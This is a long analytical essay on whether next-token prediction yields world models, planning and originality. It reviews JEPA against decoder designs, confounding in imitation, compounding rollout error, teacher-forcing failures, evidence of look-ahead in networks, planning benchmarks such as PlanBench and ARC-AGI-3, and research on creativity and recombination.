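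Pascale Fung, a co-founder of AMI Labs, made the company's case at the machine-learning conference ICML in July 2026. She said that language models learn about the world second-hand and optimise the wrong thing, according to Leiphone's edited Chinese transcript, *AMI Labs 冯雁：AI 迈向现实世界，世界模型不可或缺*. She cited PhysBench, a test of questions about physical scenes, on which people scored 95.9% and the best model that answers in text scored below 52%. That gap shows that those models were weak but doesn't show that a JEPA would be strong. Her more direct comparison used IntPhys 2, a harder successor to IntPhys. Generative models scored 55.6% at best and JEPAs beat the general-purpose models, but people were nearly perfect.

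### A range of objectives

Dubois argues that a language model is a special case of a world model, not a rival to it. He formalizes this by treating the text so far as the state, adding a token as the only possible action, and the longer text as the result. He then orders training objectives from next-token prediction through multi-token and next-latent prediction to JEPA. Each step relaxes one restriction on the model.

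The formal claim is correct, but a program that typed random letters would meet the same definition, because the rule for adding a token to a text is trivial and has nothing to do with kettles or planets. The definition therefore can't show that a language model accurately models anything outside the text. For that, Dubois relies on experiments such as those on Othello-GPT. *Why We Need World Models for AGI* (2026) argues the opposite side, but it also describes the mismatch between the two kinds of model as a matter of degree. It says language models may behave like world models in narrow, well-documented areas, but calls this behaviour fragile.

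Zhu points out that even the order of the tokens changes what a predictor learns. The network learns to predict consequences if the records put each action before its result, and to choose actions as the people in the records did if they put the situation before the action.

Dubois thinks training becomes much harder at the JEPA end, because it requires recordings that pair each action with its result. He estimates the supply at about a billion samples, compared with ten trillion tokens of text. V-JEPA 2 suggests the problem is less severe, since it learned mostly from ordinary video and used action data only in the final stage of training.

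### Xing's case for keeping the decoder

In *Critiques of World Models* (2025), Eric Xing, president of the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence, agrees with LeCun that a world model should predict in a compact internal space. But he wants a *decoder* that turns each predicted embedding back into an observation, so that training can compare the predicted observation with the actual one.

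A model with a decoder can't minimize its loss by giving every video the same embedding, a failure called collapse, because the decoder would then produce the same picture every time. However, no working JEPA uses the bare objective that leads to collapse.

The other part is a theorem:

L_latent ≤ L_gen + ε

L_latent is the error in the predicted embedding, L_gen is the error in the decoded observation, and ε is small if the encoder can recover an embedding from its decoded picture. A model that predicts observations well must therefore predict embeddings well, but the reverse is not guaranteed. The inequality also requires a condition on scale. If the encoder multiplied every value by 100 and the decoder divided by 100, they would undo each other perfectly, but L_latent would be 100 times L_gen.

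Even with that repaired, the theorem doesn't settle the main disagreement. LeCun wants a model that can have a low loss while getting the grass wrong. Xing worries that the encoder will also drop something that matters later, such as a thin cable across a robot's path. Neither loss measures which details will matter. *VJEPA* (2026) proves that embeddings can in principle hold everything needed for the best possible control, even if the model never reconstructs pixels, but training may not find such embeddings.

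Decoding can also lose information. In *Imagine, Don't Narrate*, three small text generators learned how hidden factors such as trust change during simulated conversations. By the fifth step ahead, their text had lost 89% to 100% of the information about these factors, although it was present inside the models.

Xing's institute has built a system based on his plan. *PAN* (2025) describes a vision encoder, a language model that predicts the next internal state from an action described in words, and a video generator as the decoder. On the team's own benchmark, PAN beat other open models at simulating actions and stayed consistent for longer. It also helped a planning program choose better actions. The team's breakdown of these gains doesn't include a version of PAN trained with a JEPA loss, so it's hard to tell from the results whether the decoder is what helped.

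The two designs can also be closer than the argument suggests. In *Ken Huang — World Models, Architectures, and the Next Phase of AI*, a set of notes on a survey of the March 2026 debate between LeCun and Xing, bayesiansapien (2026) observes that Xing's design with a weak decoder is nearly a JEPA.

Robotics will probably test the disagreement first. In *Should we predict pixels for world models in robotics?*, the Princeton roboticist animajumdar (2026) expects video models to dominate for two or three years, because they have a clear training target, people can see their mistakes, and the film and social media industries are paying for their development. But he finds that video models used in robotics rarely stay good beyond 20 or 30 seconds, and he doubts that anyone needs to predict every pixel of the next hour. Over about five years, he would bet on JEPAs as a critical component, provided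 that the features that are easy for a JEPA to predict are the ones a robot needs.

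## How planning differs from prediction

Even if a robot could predict the exact effect of each arm movement, it would still have to choose one. In the V-JEPA 2 experiments, people supplied the goal and a search program chose the movements. The claim that prediction suffices for planning means that a pure predictor can make such choices with nothing added.

### Choosing by consequences

Planning means choosing actions by their expected consequences for a goal. Zhu distinguishes a *policy*, the rule for choosing actions, from a *forward model*, which predicts what they would cause. A planner uses the forward model to compare actions before committing to one. If R scores the outcome against the goal, the planner looks for the sequence of actions a that makes

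E[R | do(a)]

as large as possible. It therefore needs a way to score outcomes as well as a way to predict them. For this reason Yang (2026), in *World Models as an Intermediary between Agents and the Real World*, counts a model of rewards as part of an agent's world model.

A system can act well without planning. A new delivery driver can copy a colleague's route, and a commuter may turn left at the same corner every morning from habit. The difference between planning and acting without it shows when the goal or the consequences change. In 1982 Christopher Adams trained rats to press a lever for sugar pellets, then gave them an aversion to the pellets by pairing them with illness. Afterwards, rats with little training pressed the lever less, while rats with a lot of training pressed it as much as before.

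A system can perform very well from habit, without planning. In *Grandmaster-Level Chess Without Search*, Anian Ruoss and colleagues (2024) trained a transformer to predict the scores that the chess program Stockfish gave to about 15 billion moves. The transformer played the legal move with the best predicted score and reached a grandmaster's rating in fast online games against people. It had learned to predict the results of Stockfish's planning, so strong play alone can't show that a network plans.

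### Whether a predictor can have a goal

Sutton's objection begins with the claim that language models lack goals. He told Patel that having a goal is the essence of intelligence, and cited John McCarthy's definition of intelligence as the computational part of the ability to achieve goals. When Patel suggested that a language model's goal is to predict the next token, Sutton answered that this doesn't count because it changes nothing in the world. He argued that without a goal, none of the things people say is the right thing to say.

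On his account, a complete agent has a policy, a way of working out its current state, a model of what its actions cause, and a *value function*, which estimates how well things are going. In chess, capturing a piece raises the estimated chance of winning, and the increase immediately reinforces the move that led to it. The loss in next-token training contains no such signal. It rewards a model equally for predicting a blunder or a brilliant move, as long as the player in the record made it.

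The usual reply is that the goal can be in the text. A predictor given the words "White won this game" has to predict moves that fit a win. The small language models trained on recorded household chores also predicted almost perfectly how the environment responded to actions, so Sutton's claim that language models predict only what people say is too strong.

Predicting what successful people did is different from choosing what would succeed. Suppose a chess sacrifice wins 90% of the time for players who know the follow-up moves and 10% for everyone else. If only 5% of the players who try it know those moves, it wins 14% of the time in the recorded games. If a quiet move wins 50%, a model trained to predict those games and asked to produce a win will shift towards the quiet move, even if it could play the sacrifice's follow-up moves itself. *Limitations of Agents Simulated by Predictive Models*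 (2024) calls this *predictor-policy incoherence*. The model's choice depends on how well the people in its data would have continued, when it should depend on how well the model itself will continue. In the paper's simple demonstrations, retraining the model on its own actions removed the problem.

Sutton concedes that mathematics is different, because a system can compute what follows from a step and be given the goal of finding a proof. In 2026 he told Sequoia Capital that the field had no instances of learning a model and then planning with it, though he added that there was probably a counterexample. DeepMind's MuZero, from 2019, is a well-known one. It learned its own models of Go, chess, shogi and Atari games and searched with them. Khurram Javed, who founded a company with Sutton, narrowed Sutton's claim to models built on abstractions that the system has discovered for itself, similar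 to how people plan in terms of flights and meetings instead of milliseconds.

Sutton's argument shows that next-token training doesn't select actions for their consequences, but it doesn't rule out that a trained network can pursue a goal given in its prompt.

### When a model treats its own action as evidence

A predictor that starts to act also faces a problem of inference. *Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch et al., 2021) explains it with two boxes, one holding a prize and the other a frog. An expert knows which box holds the prize and always opens that one. A model learns from records that include which box the expert opened and what was inside, but not what the expert knew.

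The model predicts as well as anyone could. It gives each box a probability of one half, and once the expert has opened box 1, it is certain the prize is there. When the model has to imitate the expert, it still gives each box a probability of one half, so it picks one at random, say box 1. It learned from the records that whoever opens box 1 finds the prize there, so it is again certain of the prize, even though the true chance is one half.

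The expert's choice depended on where the prize was, so it carried information about the prize. The model's choice did not. In the notation for interventions,

P(prize | box 1) = 1, but P(prize | do(box 1)) = 1/2

Statisticians call the expert's hidden knowledge a *confounder* because it influences both the choice and the result. To avoid the mistake, a model has to *condition* on what it observes, updating its estimate of the hidden facts, but treat its own actions as *interventions*. These provide no evidence about the hidden facts until their effects appear.

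The error can persist even after repeated failures. Ortega and colleagues simulated a row of five slot machines, one of which pays out 75% of the time and the others 25%. A fairly reliable expert picks the best machine 60% of the time and each of the others 10%. Suppose a model imitates this expert and plays machine 3. The table shows how much the result multiplies the odds that machine 3, rather than any one other machine, is the best.

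| Result | Model conditions on its own choice | Model treats its choice as an intervention |
|---|---|---|
| Payout | 18 | 3 |
| No payout | 2 | 1/3 |

In the middle column, the model treats the choice as an expert's recommendation, which multiplies the odds by six. A loss then divides them by only three, so the model becomes more confident in machine 3 even when that machine loses. In one simulated run of 20 rounds, a model of this kind never played the best machine, chose the same wrong one 19 times, and won five rounds. Two of its three runs settled mostly on a wrong machine, while all three runs that treated choices as interventions ended mostly on the best one.

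Language models can make the same mistake with words. A mechanic who writes "the fault is in the fuel pump" has usually looked at the car. When a model generates that sentence without having looked at it, it still uses the sentence to predict the next one, and the continuation that fits best is one in which the pump is broken.

How much this matters depends on what the records leave out. Ortega and colleagues expect the effect to be negligible where the observations already reveal what the expert knew, as when a model that imitates drivers can see most of the road they saw. They also describe a remedy. During training, the model takes its own action, the expert then reveals what the right action would have been, and the loss compares the model's prediction with the expert's answer. This needs an expert who can respond to the model's actions. Recorded demonstrations, however many, are not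 enough in general because they don't show what the same expert would have done after a different choice.

The problem is also smaller when the people in the records had to investigate, because a pure predictor can learn to investigate if its data contains enough examples. *Passive learning of active causal strategies in agents and language models* (2023) describes agents that learned only by imitating experts. The experts ran experiments to discover which variables mattered, then used the results. On new problems, the agents also experimented, and they used causal links that had never appeared in their training data. According to the paper, confounding remains a challenge for passive learners, and agents with active training will probably develop more robust strategies.

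### How errors grow over many steps

LeCun's best-known argument against language models concerns the length of their answers. Suppose each token has a probability e of taking the answer outside the set of correct ones. The chance that an answer of n tokens is correct is then

(1 − e)ⁿ

With e = 0.01 and n = 100, this is 0.37. With n = 500, it is less than 0.01.

The formula assumes that errors are independent, equally likely at every token and impossible to correct. Real answers seldom meet these conditions. Many token choices, such as "begin" or "start", are very unlikely to make an answer wrong. A model can also detect and correct a mistake, as Patel pointed out to Sutton. If it corrects nine errors in ten, the effective error rate falls to 0.001, and the chance of a correct 100-token answer rises to 0.90. The formula also implies that cutting e by a factor of ten allows answers about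 ten times as long at the same reliability, so the maximum practical length increases as models improve.

Nor is the problem specific to next-token training. It affects any system that feeds its own outputs back in, including a world model that predicts a state, then uses the prediction to predict the next. Suppose each step adds an error of at most ε, and the dynamics can stretch an existing error by at most a factor L per step. After K steps, the error is at most

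ε · (1 + L + L² + … + Lᴷ⁻¹)

*Understanding Rollout Error in Graph World Models* (2026) distinguishes three cases by L, the largest factor by which one step can multiply an existing error. If L is below 1, existing errors shrink at each step and the total stays limited. If L is 1, the total can grow in proportion to the number of steps, and if L is above 1, it can grow geometrically. If each step adds an error of at most ε = 0.01, the limit after 100 steps is 0.1 for L = 0.9, 1 for L = 1, and nearly 1,400 for L = 1.1. These are worst cases, but small errors often do grow in a stack of plates or a hand's grip on a slippery cup.

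A model can avoid chaining predictions by predicting the final state directly. *Beyond Myopic World Models* (2026) proves that this stops errors from being amplified at each step, but notes that the model then has to learn a harder prediction. Another remedy is to observe the world again after every action, as the V-JEPA 2 robots did, so that errors have little time to grow. *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (2026) recommends returning to observations, but adds that no known remedy eliminates the problem.

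### A claimed proof that learned models must drift

In *Identifiability Without Gaussianity*, Dobrin and Chmiel (2026) make the much stronger claim that a large class of learned world models must drift away from reality on nearly every physical system, regardless of their size or the amount of training data.

They build on a theorem about LeJEPA, a version of LeCun's architecture that avoids collapse by forcing its embeddings into a bell-shaped (Gaussian) distribution. In *When Does LeJEPA Learn a World Model?*, Klindt, LeCun and Balestriero (2026) proved that LeJEPA recovers the true variables of certain simple random worlds, up to a rotation, if those variables are Gaussian. No other distribution gives this guarantee within the class of worlds they studied. Drift does not appear in the paper's theorems.

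Dobrin and Chmiel add that if the variables aren't Gaussian, the embedding is slightly distorted, and the distortion introduces error into the prediction at every step. If each step adds an error of κ and the system neither shrinks nor amplifies earlier errors, the prediction will drift past a tolerance δ after δ/κ steps. With κ = 0.01 and δ = 1, that is 100 steps.

The proof assumes that the errors don't cancel and that they add up to at least κ per step. Dobrin and Chmiel state this assumption openly, but it is very close to the conclusion. They checked the algebra of their main theorems with the proof program Lean, which can confirm that a conclusion follows from its assumptions but not that the assumptions are true.

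A more basic difficulty is that a distorted embedding can still give correct predictions. A model that stored the cube of every position could predict without error by applying the correct rule for cubes and taking the cube root at the end. Klindt and colleagues note that even when the variables aren't Gaussian, theory guarantees recovering them up to this kind of order-preserving distortion. Dobrin and Chmiel prove a minimum error without any assumption about cancelling, but only for a linear readout, which can't take cube roots.

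The theorem doesn't cover language models trained on next tokens. The proposed alternative avoids drift by running a system's equations, which somebody must already know. Dobrin discloses in Silicon Sands News' *Right Once Drift Wrong* that he founded ARYA Labs, the company developing this alternative, so he has a financial interest in it. Drift is a real problem in long simulations, but this proof doesn't show that learned models can't avoid it.

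### A puzzle that training makes look easy

Gregor Bachmann and Vaishnavh Nagarajan argue in *The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction* (2024) that the focus on accumulating errors has distracted people from a worse problem that arises during training. In next-token training, the network always receives the correct earlier tokens, even if it would have chosen others. This method, called *teacher forcing*, can keep the network from learning to make the one decision that requires planning.

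Their example is a graph shaped like a star, with several paths leading out from a central point. Suppose the paths are 7–2–9–4, 7–5–1–8 and 7–3–6–10. The network receives the links in random order, along with the start (7) and the goal (8), and has to output the path 7–5–1–8. The numbers change from puzzle to puzzle, so it can't memorise the answers.

| Token to predict | Correct tokens already supplied | What the network can do | Surprise |
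|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 7 | Trace the path back from 8, or guess | 1.58 bits if it guesses |
| 1 | 7, 5 | Look up the link that leads on from 5 | 0 |
| 8 | 7, 5, 1 | Look up the link that leads on from 1 | 0 |

Once the network has received 5, it can look up the rest of the path without considering the goal. It learns this lookup quickly because it works on every token except the first. After that, only the first token trains the network to use the goal. To predict that token, the network must trace the whole path backwards in one step, and it can no longer learn the partial steps from the training text. In the experiments, networks never learned to do this. They picked a path at random and then followed it perfectly, so with three paths they would reach the goal a third of the time.

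This happened with both a transformer and Mamba, a rival design, on new puzzles of the same kind as those used in training. The problem is hard to detect from the average loss, which is about 0.53 bits per token here and would be only 0.16 if each path had ten steps.

The failure depends partly on how the networks are trained. The same networks solve the puzzle if the training text gives the path backwards, from 8 to 7, because every step is then a lookup. Arvid Frydenlund reported in *The Mystery of the Pathological Path-star Task for Language Models* (2024) that ordinary teacher forcing can also work if the training examples show the same graph with different goals. The networks that learned to predict their own next internal state came close to solving the puzzle. A language model that can write out its working may trace the path back from the goal and then reverse it.

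Next-token prediction can teach planning when the text includes the steps that led to a decision, but may fail when the text includes only the decision. Much human writing leaves out the steps. A published proof seldom includes the approaches that failed, and a recipe doesn't include the failed attempts that came before it.

### Signs of looking ahead inside networks

Some networks look ahead even without an outside search. Erik Jenner and colleagues (2024), in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, studied the network inside the chess program Leela with the program's usual search switched off. They chose puzzles in which the right move depends on a good follow-up two turns later, after the opponent's reply.

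Researchers overwrote a chess-playing network's activity at one square at a time with activity from a slightly altered position. Overwriting the square where the follow-up move would land damaged the choice of the first move far more than overwriting most other squares. Using a small probe, they could also read that later move from the network's activity with 92% accuracy in positions where the network found one clear best line. The network therefore uses information about a future move to choose the present one, which heuristics based only on the current position wouldn't explain.

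Leela's network, however, learned by playing against itself and predicting the moves that its own search chose. The experiment shows that a fixed stack of layers can carry out some planning, but not that it would have learned to do so by predicting moves in human games.

In the 2025 study that traced how Claude adds two numbers, researchers at Anthropic also examined how Claude 3.5 Haiku writes rhyming couplets. The first line ended in "grab it", and before the model began the second, its activity already represented "rabbit" and "habit" as possible endings. When the researchers suppressed "rabbit", the model wrote a different line that ended in "habit". When they inserted "green", it wrote a sensible line that ended in "green". The chosen ending affected the words before it, so the model did more than find a rhyme when it reached the end of the line.

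Choosing a rhyme before writing the line is planning over about ten words. The model that did this had more training after prediction, but learning to plan this way also helps with prediction. A poet usually has the rhyme in mind while writing the rest of the line, so a model that anticipates the rhyme can predict the earlier words better.

It is less clear how often language models prepare for tokens further ahead. In *Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?* (2024), Wilson Wu, John Morris and Lionel Levine distinguished work that a network does only for later tokens from work that helps with the current token and happens to be useful later. A small transformer clearly did the first kind on an artificial task. On ordinary text, most of the work they found looked like the second kind, though the first kind increased with model size.

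### From stacked blocks to unexplained games

Planning benchmarks score a model's plans without examining its internal workings. The standard puzzle for language models is Blocksworld, in which the model must plan how to rearrange stacks of blocks by moving one at a time. A program can check every step of the plan. Karthik Valmeekam, Subbarao Kambhampati and colleagues, who built a set of such tests called PlanBench, found that GPT-4 solved only about 35% of 600 small problems.

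To test whether models had learned to plan or had only seen similar puzzles, the researchers also replaced the action names with unrelated words, such as "attack" for picking up a block. The logic stayed the same, so the change doesn't affect an ordinary planning program, but the language models' scores fell below 5%.

Reasoning models, which learn through reinforcement learning to write long solutions before answering, have done better on planning tests than earlier models. In *LLMs Still Can't Plan; Can LRMs?* (2024), Valmeekam, Kaya Stechly and Kambhampati reported that OpenAI's o1-preview solved 97.8% of the ordinary problems and 52.8% of the disguised ones. It solved only about 24% of longer problems, which needed at least 20 steps. In *The 2025 Planning Performance of Frontier Large Language Models*, Augusto Corrêa, André Pereira and Jendrik Seipp tested GPT-5 on much harder problems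 from an international planning competition. It solved about as many as LAMA, a respected planning program. Disguising the names still lowered its score, but less than it had for earlier models.

All these problems come with their rules stated, but in ARC-AGI-3, a test that the ARC Prize Foundation released in March 2026, the system has to discover the rules by acting. It sees a grid of coloured squares and a few possible actions, with no instructions, and has to find out what the actions do, what the goal is and how to reach it. Its score also depends on how few actions it needs compared with people, who can solve every game. The foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.6, the highest-scoring of the leading models at release, scored 0.50%.

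The scores then rose quickly. Claude Opus 5 reached 30.16% in July. In September, *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (2026), from the foundation, reported two scores for the same model on the same day, 62.7% and 99.9%.

The difference comes from the harness, the program that shows the model each new grid, keeps a record of the game and passes on the model's moves. The lower score came from the foundation's standard harness, which is the same for every company's models, so it is the one to compare with earlier results. The higher score came from using features OpenAI designed to manage the model's context, the text and images it can draw on at a given moment. A long game produces more material than a model can easily use, and the model's moves depend on which of its earlier discoveries are still available to it. Much of the gap between Astra's lower score and a nearly perfect one therefore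 seems to have been due to record-keeping, though we can't tell from the two scores alone which feature made the difference.

These results count against Sutton's statement that language models make no changes when something unexpected happens. A system that discovers the rules of an unfamiliar game has to revise its expectations when a move fails, even though its parameters stay fixed. The results are much weaker evidence about the planning claim, because GPT-6 Astra is far from a pure predictor.

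### What competence at many goals implies

In *General Agents Contain World Models* (2025), Jonathan Richens and colleagues at Google DeepMind asked what must be true of an agent that can already reach many different goals. They assumed an environment with a finite number of states, fixed rules and nothing hidden, in which the agent can get from any state to any other.

Their theorem concerns goals made up of as many as n steps. Suppose the agent's chance of reaching each such goal is at least (1 − δ) times the best possible. Then its choices alone are enough to estimate the probability P that a given action in a given state leads to a given next state, with an error of at most

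√( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

The proof works by giving the agent a series of choices. Suppose pushing a door opens it with some unknown probability P. The researchers give the agent a goal it can meet in either of two ways: the door opens at most 30 times in 100 pushes, or it opens more than 30 times. The agent's first action shows which it is aiming for. They then repeat this with 31, 32 and so on. From the number at which a competent agent switches, the researchers can estimate the probability it acts as if the door has of opening. If P is 1/2 and the agent is perfect, the estimate is within 0.07 of P when n is 101, and within 0.007 when n is 10,001.

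The model the theorem guarantees is a world model in the control sense, since it gives the effects of actions. If Sutton accepts that language-model agents are competent at many long tasks, he must also accept that they have such a model, at least in environments like those the theorem covers. Richens and colleagues also prove that the result fails for agents that pursue only one-step goals, because such an agent can act perfectly without its choices revealing how likely each outcome is.

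The theorem doesn't show that next-token training produces competent agents, or that an agent uses its model to make decisions. It also doesn't show the converse, that an accurate world model makes a system good at reaching goals. Klindt and colleagues come closest to showing this. They prove that planning with LeJEPA's embeddings gives the same plan as planning with the true variables if the embeddings are a pure rotation of those variables. But their proof takes as given the value of each outcome, the effects of each action and a perfect planner. A beginner who has memorized the rules of chess has a complete and exact model of what every move does, but will still lose to almost anyone who can think three moves ahead.

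## The claim that predictors only recombine what they have seen

Critics of language models think a network trained on human text can rearrange what people have already thought but can't add to it. Chess has a similar limit. A player who thinks far enough ahead can find a move that nobody has played before, but searching among legal moves will never produce a different game.

### What would count as more than recombination

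The claim is true of words but unimportant, because nearly every sentence anyone writes consists of existing words. It is more interesting if it means that a model can only connect known ideas or apply known methods to new problems. In its strongest form, the claim is that a model can never produce a basic concept, such as a gravitational field, that its training data lacks.

The philosopher Margaret Boden similarly distinguished three kinds of creativity. *Roll the dice & look before you leap* (Nagarajan, Wu and colleagues, 2025) bases experiments on two of them. *Combinational* creativity means "making unfamiliar combinations of familiar ideas", as puns and analogies do. *Exploratory* creativity means finding new things within a set of rules, as composers do when they write fugues. *Transformational* creativity changes the rules, allowing ideas the old rules excluded. For example, mathematicians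 arrived at non-Euclidean geometry by dropping Euclid's assumption about parallel lines.

Most critics would say that language models are capable of the first kind of creativity but not the last. However, dropping an assumption to see what follows is a familiar method, and a model can learn it from thousands of texts. Someone who applies a known method to known axioms is recombining, and may still produce a new geometry.

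Well-known inventions are just as hard to classify. DeepMind's AlphaGo startled professional players with move 37 of its second game against Lee Sedol in 2016. The move was exploratory with respect to the rules of Go, since it was legal, but a Go teacher might call it transformational because it broke a convention about where to play early in a game. AlphaGo's network had estimated about a 1 in 10,000 chance that a person would play it. A pure predictor of human games would almost never have chosen the move, and AlphaGo chose it because it also used reinforcement learning and search.

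In the 2000s, Cameron Browne's program Ludi invented a board game, Yavalath, although inventing a game like Go seems to require much more than playing it well. Ludi combined rules from existing games, played the resulting games against itself and kept the most promising ones. A company later sold Yavalath, and most people would call it a new game even though its parts were already known.

Calculus looks like either a combination of earlier ideas or a new concept, depending on the level at which it is described. Before Newton and Leibniz, mathematicians could find tangents and areas for many curves. Newton and Leibniz gave general rules for both and showed that each operation undoes the other. They also made the rate of change a quantity people could calculate with in its own right.

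### Whether a new idea is too improbable to write

One argument for the critics' claim starts from the training objective:

1. Training teaches a model to give high probability to what people would write next.
2. People seldom write a new idea, so the model gives it a low probability.
3. A model writes what it considers probable.
4. Therefore it will not write a new idea.

The third premise is the weak one. Models don't always pick the likeliest token, and any particular long text is extremely improbable. If each token of an ordinary 100-token paragraph carries 2 bits of surprise, the paragraph has a probability of about 1 in 10⁶⁰, yet models routinely write such paragraphs. The chance that a model expresses an idea is the total probability of all the texts that would express it. If that chance is one in a million, a million samples will probably include the idea, but somebody then has to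 recognise it.

A prompt can also make the idea more likely. But a predictor continues a prompt the way the people who wrote its training data would have. Most proofs of famous open conjectures announced on the internet are wrong, so a prompt that announces one may produce another wrong proof. Prompting works best when the prompt contains something that distinguishes good ideas from bad ones.

### Many samples with similar ideas

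Drawing more samples helps only if they differ. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) collected 50 answers from each of 25 language models to each of 100 open-ended requests. They converted the answers to embeddings and measured their similarity on a scale where 1 means the embeddings point in the same direction. In 79% of cases, the average similarity between one model's answers to the same request was above 0.8. Between different models, the averages ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. Two of Alibaba's Qwen models produced the same motto for a self-help page, word for word.

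Those numbers should be compared with a baseline, because answers to the same request share a topic, a length and a tone. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues, 2026) measured the similarity of answers that responded to the same request with different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief. The median was 0.70 to 0.72, and 20% to 32% of these pairs scored above 0.8. Jiang and colleagues had found that 61% of same-request pairs scored above 0.8, even with a sampling method meant to increase variety. So the answers do repeat some ideas, but much of their similarity comes from responding to the same request.

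Schaeffer and colleagues also used a language model to classify 750 metaphors about time, written by 15 newer models, by what they compared time to. A river appeared in 80.5% of them, and in 90% of a set of older answers from Jiang's team. People have compared time to a river since antiquity, but neither group had reliable figures for how often people would do so if given the same task. Schaeffer's team tried to collect human answers online, but suspected that language models had written most of them.

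When the prompt described the model as a poet known for startling imagery, the embeddings of its answers were much more spread out. Among answers that a labelling model could classify, the share using the most common idea for a topic fell from 48% to about 35%. The effective number of ideas rose only from 3.3 to 4.0, which was not statistically significant. Changing the prompt can therefore steer a model away from its most common idea, but there is little evidence here that it produced many more ideas.

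These models had all received further training after the prediction stage, which may have narrowed their answers. The results apply more to the chatbots people use than to models trained only to predict.

### Choosing the punchline first

Nagarajan and colleagues avoided this difficulty by training models on small artificial tasks where a program can check every output for originality. One task imitates the joke "What kind of shoes do spies wear? Sneakers." Whoever made up the joke needed the answer before the question, because "sneakers" connects shoes with spies.

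In the artificial version, each "parent" has several "children", and the model has to write two children followed by their shared parent. Another task asks for three points that are all connected in a network the model has learned. The remaining two ask for a shuffled list of links that would form a circle or a line if somebody put them in order. The first pair imitates combinational creativity and the second exploratory creativity. The score is

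(number of different outputs that are valid and not in the training data) / (number of outputs)

As with the star-shaped graphs, next-token training teaches the network to look up the last token, here the parent, instead of choosing it in advance. The network then has to learn which children can follow which. If there are 100 parents with ten children each, it has to learn 9,000 ordered pairs of siblings, while a network that chose the parent first would need to learn only the 1,000 links between parents and children.

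Nagarajan and colleagues compared this with a form of multi-token training in which the network predicts the whole output without seeing the output's earlier tokens. Adding this objective raised the score of a 2-billion-parameter language model nearly fivefold on the first two tasks. With next-token training alone, the model repeated its training examples more often. Small transformers gained little or nothing from the multi-token objective. A small diffusion model also beat a next-token transformer of similar size.

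Nagarajan and colleagues also put a random string of characters before each training example and gave the trained model new strings at test time. The larger model then produced varied, original outputs even when it always chose the most likely token. Without the strings, ordinary random sampling produced almost no such outputs. A random choice at the start may help a network coordinate its later choices, but the researchers say they don't fully understand the effect or know whether it carries over to realistic data.

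Next-token training was inefficient on these tasks, but the researchers don't claim that it makes originality impossible. They expect the gap to shrink with more data. All the new outputs follow the same pattern as the training examples, so the experiments don't test transformational creativity.

### Whether a learner can leave the span of its examples

A second argument is that a network fits a smooth function to its training examples, so it can fill in cases between them but not cases beyond them. It would then be unable to produce an invention that lies beyond everything in the data.

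François Chollet, who created the ARC puzzles, has given the best-known version of this claim. In his view, a language model stores a huge number of small programs absorbed from text. It can retrieve and blend them, but by itself it can't write a new program for a situation unlike those it was trained on. His argument doesn't extend to systems that search for a solution while working on a problem. In December 2024, he credited OpenAI's o3, a reasoning model, with real progress in adapting to unfamiliar tasks.

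The video models that failed on balls outside the training range of speeds fit this argument. But the same models did well on new combinations of familiar objects, and combinations can take a learner a long way from any single example. With 1,000 skills, the number of possible sets of five is

1000 × 999 × 998 × 997 × 996 / (5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1) ≈ 8.25 trillion

Arora and Goyal (2023), in *A Theory for Emergence of Complex Skills in Language Models*, point out that sets of skills can far outnumber the texts in a training corpus, so a model that handles even a tenth of these sets must handle many it never saw. They also derive from the scaling formula that a model should improve at combinations of skills almost as fast as at single skills. This assumes that each piece of text draws on a random set of skills, and that the model's misunderstandings closely track the removable part of its loss.

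Yu, Kaur and colleagues tested this claim in *Skill-Mix* (2023), using 101 language skills and 100 uncommon topics. In one example, GPT-4 had to write three sentences about duelling that showed self-serving bias, a metaphor, a statistical syllogism and everyday physics. Its answer began, "My victory in this dance with steel is as certain as an object's fall". It used four sentences at first, but shortened the answer when told to check it. When the researchers took the test themselves, they spent more than seven minutes on the average four-skill question.

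Yu and colleagues then estimated how many combinations a training corpus could contain. In a public corpus of about 50 billion sentences, an average skill appeared in at most 1.44% of sentences and an average topic in at most 0.22%. If skills occur independently, the expected number of sentences for each combination of k skills and a topic is at most

0.0144ᵏ × 0.0022 × 50,000,000,000

For five skills this is about 0.07, so the corpus should contain at most 7% of the combinations. Under the strictest marking, GPT-4 got full marks on 12% of combinations, counting the best of three attempts. At least two fifths of its successes would then be combinations that are not in the corpus. For six skills, the corpus should contain about 0.1% of the combinations, and GPT-4 succeeded on 8%.

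The researchers could check the independence assumption only for pairs of skills, and GPT-4's training data is secret. If the data were ten times larger than assumed, the estimate for five skills would no longer support the conclusion, but the estimate for six still would, by a wide margin.

*Skill Neologisms* (2026) describes a more controlled test. The researchers taught a 3-billion-parameter model special tokens for two logical skills it was bad at, and never put both skills in the same training example. The model could then use both tokens together to write a text that showed both skills. Its original training presumably included both kinds of reasoning, so the combination was new only relative to the extra training.

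These results show that models do more than repeat passages they have read. The models may still only be recombining what they have seen, because people had already supplied every skill on the lists.

### New images from old patches

Image generators are the one case where researchers can describe the recombination almost exactly. In *An analytic theory of creativity in convolutional diffusion models*, Kamb and Ganguli (2024) begin by asking why diffusion models produce new images, when a model that learned its training objective perfectly on a finite set of images could produce only those images.

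At each step, such a model estimates which training image the noisy picture came from. If x is the noisy picture, yᵢ is a training image, a is the factor by which the process has faded the original and σ is the noise level, the probability of yᵢ is

wᵢ = exp(−‖x − a·yᵢ‖² / 2σ²) / Σⱼ exp(−‖x − a·yⱼ‖² / 2σ²)

The model moves the picture towards each training image in proportion to that image's probability. This brings the picture closer to the most likely image, which raises its probability further, and the process repeats until the picture is a copy of that image. Any original picture must therefore come from a model that has not learned its objective perfectly.

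Kamb and Ganguli trace this failure to two features of convolutional networks. Each pixel depends only on nearby pixels, and the network treats a patch in much the same way wherever it appears in the image. The network therefore makes the same estimate separately for each patch, so one part can move towards an ear from one training photograph while another moves towards a collar from a different one. The result is a mosaic of training patches that fit their immediate surroundings.

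A perfect learner trained on two images, one all black and one all white, could draw only those two. A learner that processes only three-by-three patches can draw any pattern in which each pixel has the majority colour of the patch around it, and the number of such patterns grows exponentially with image size.

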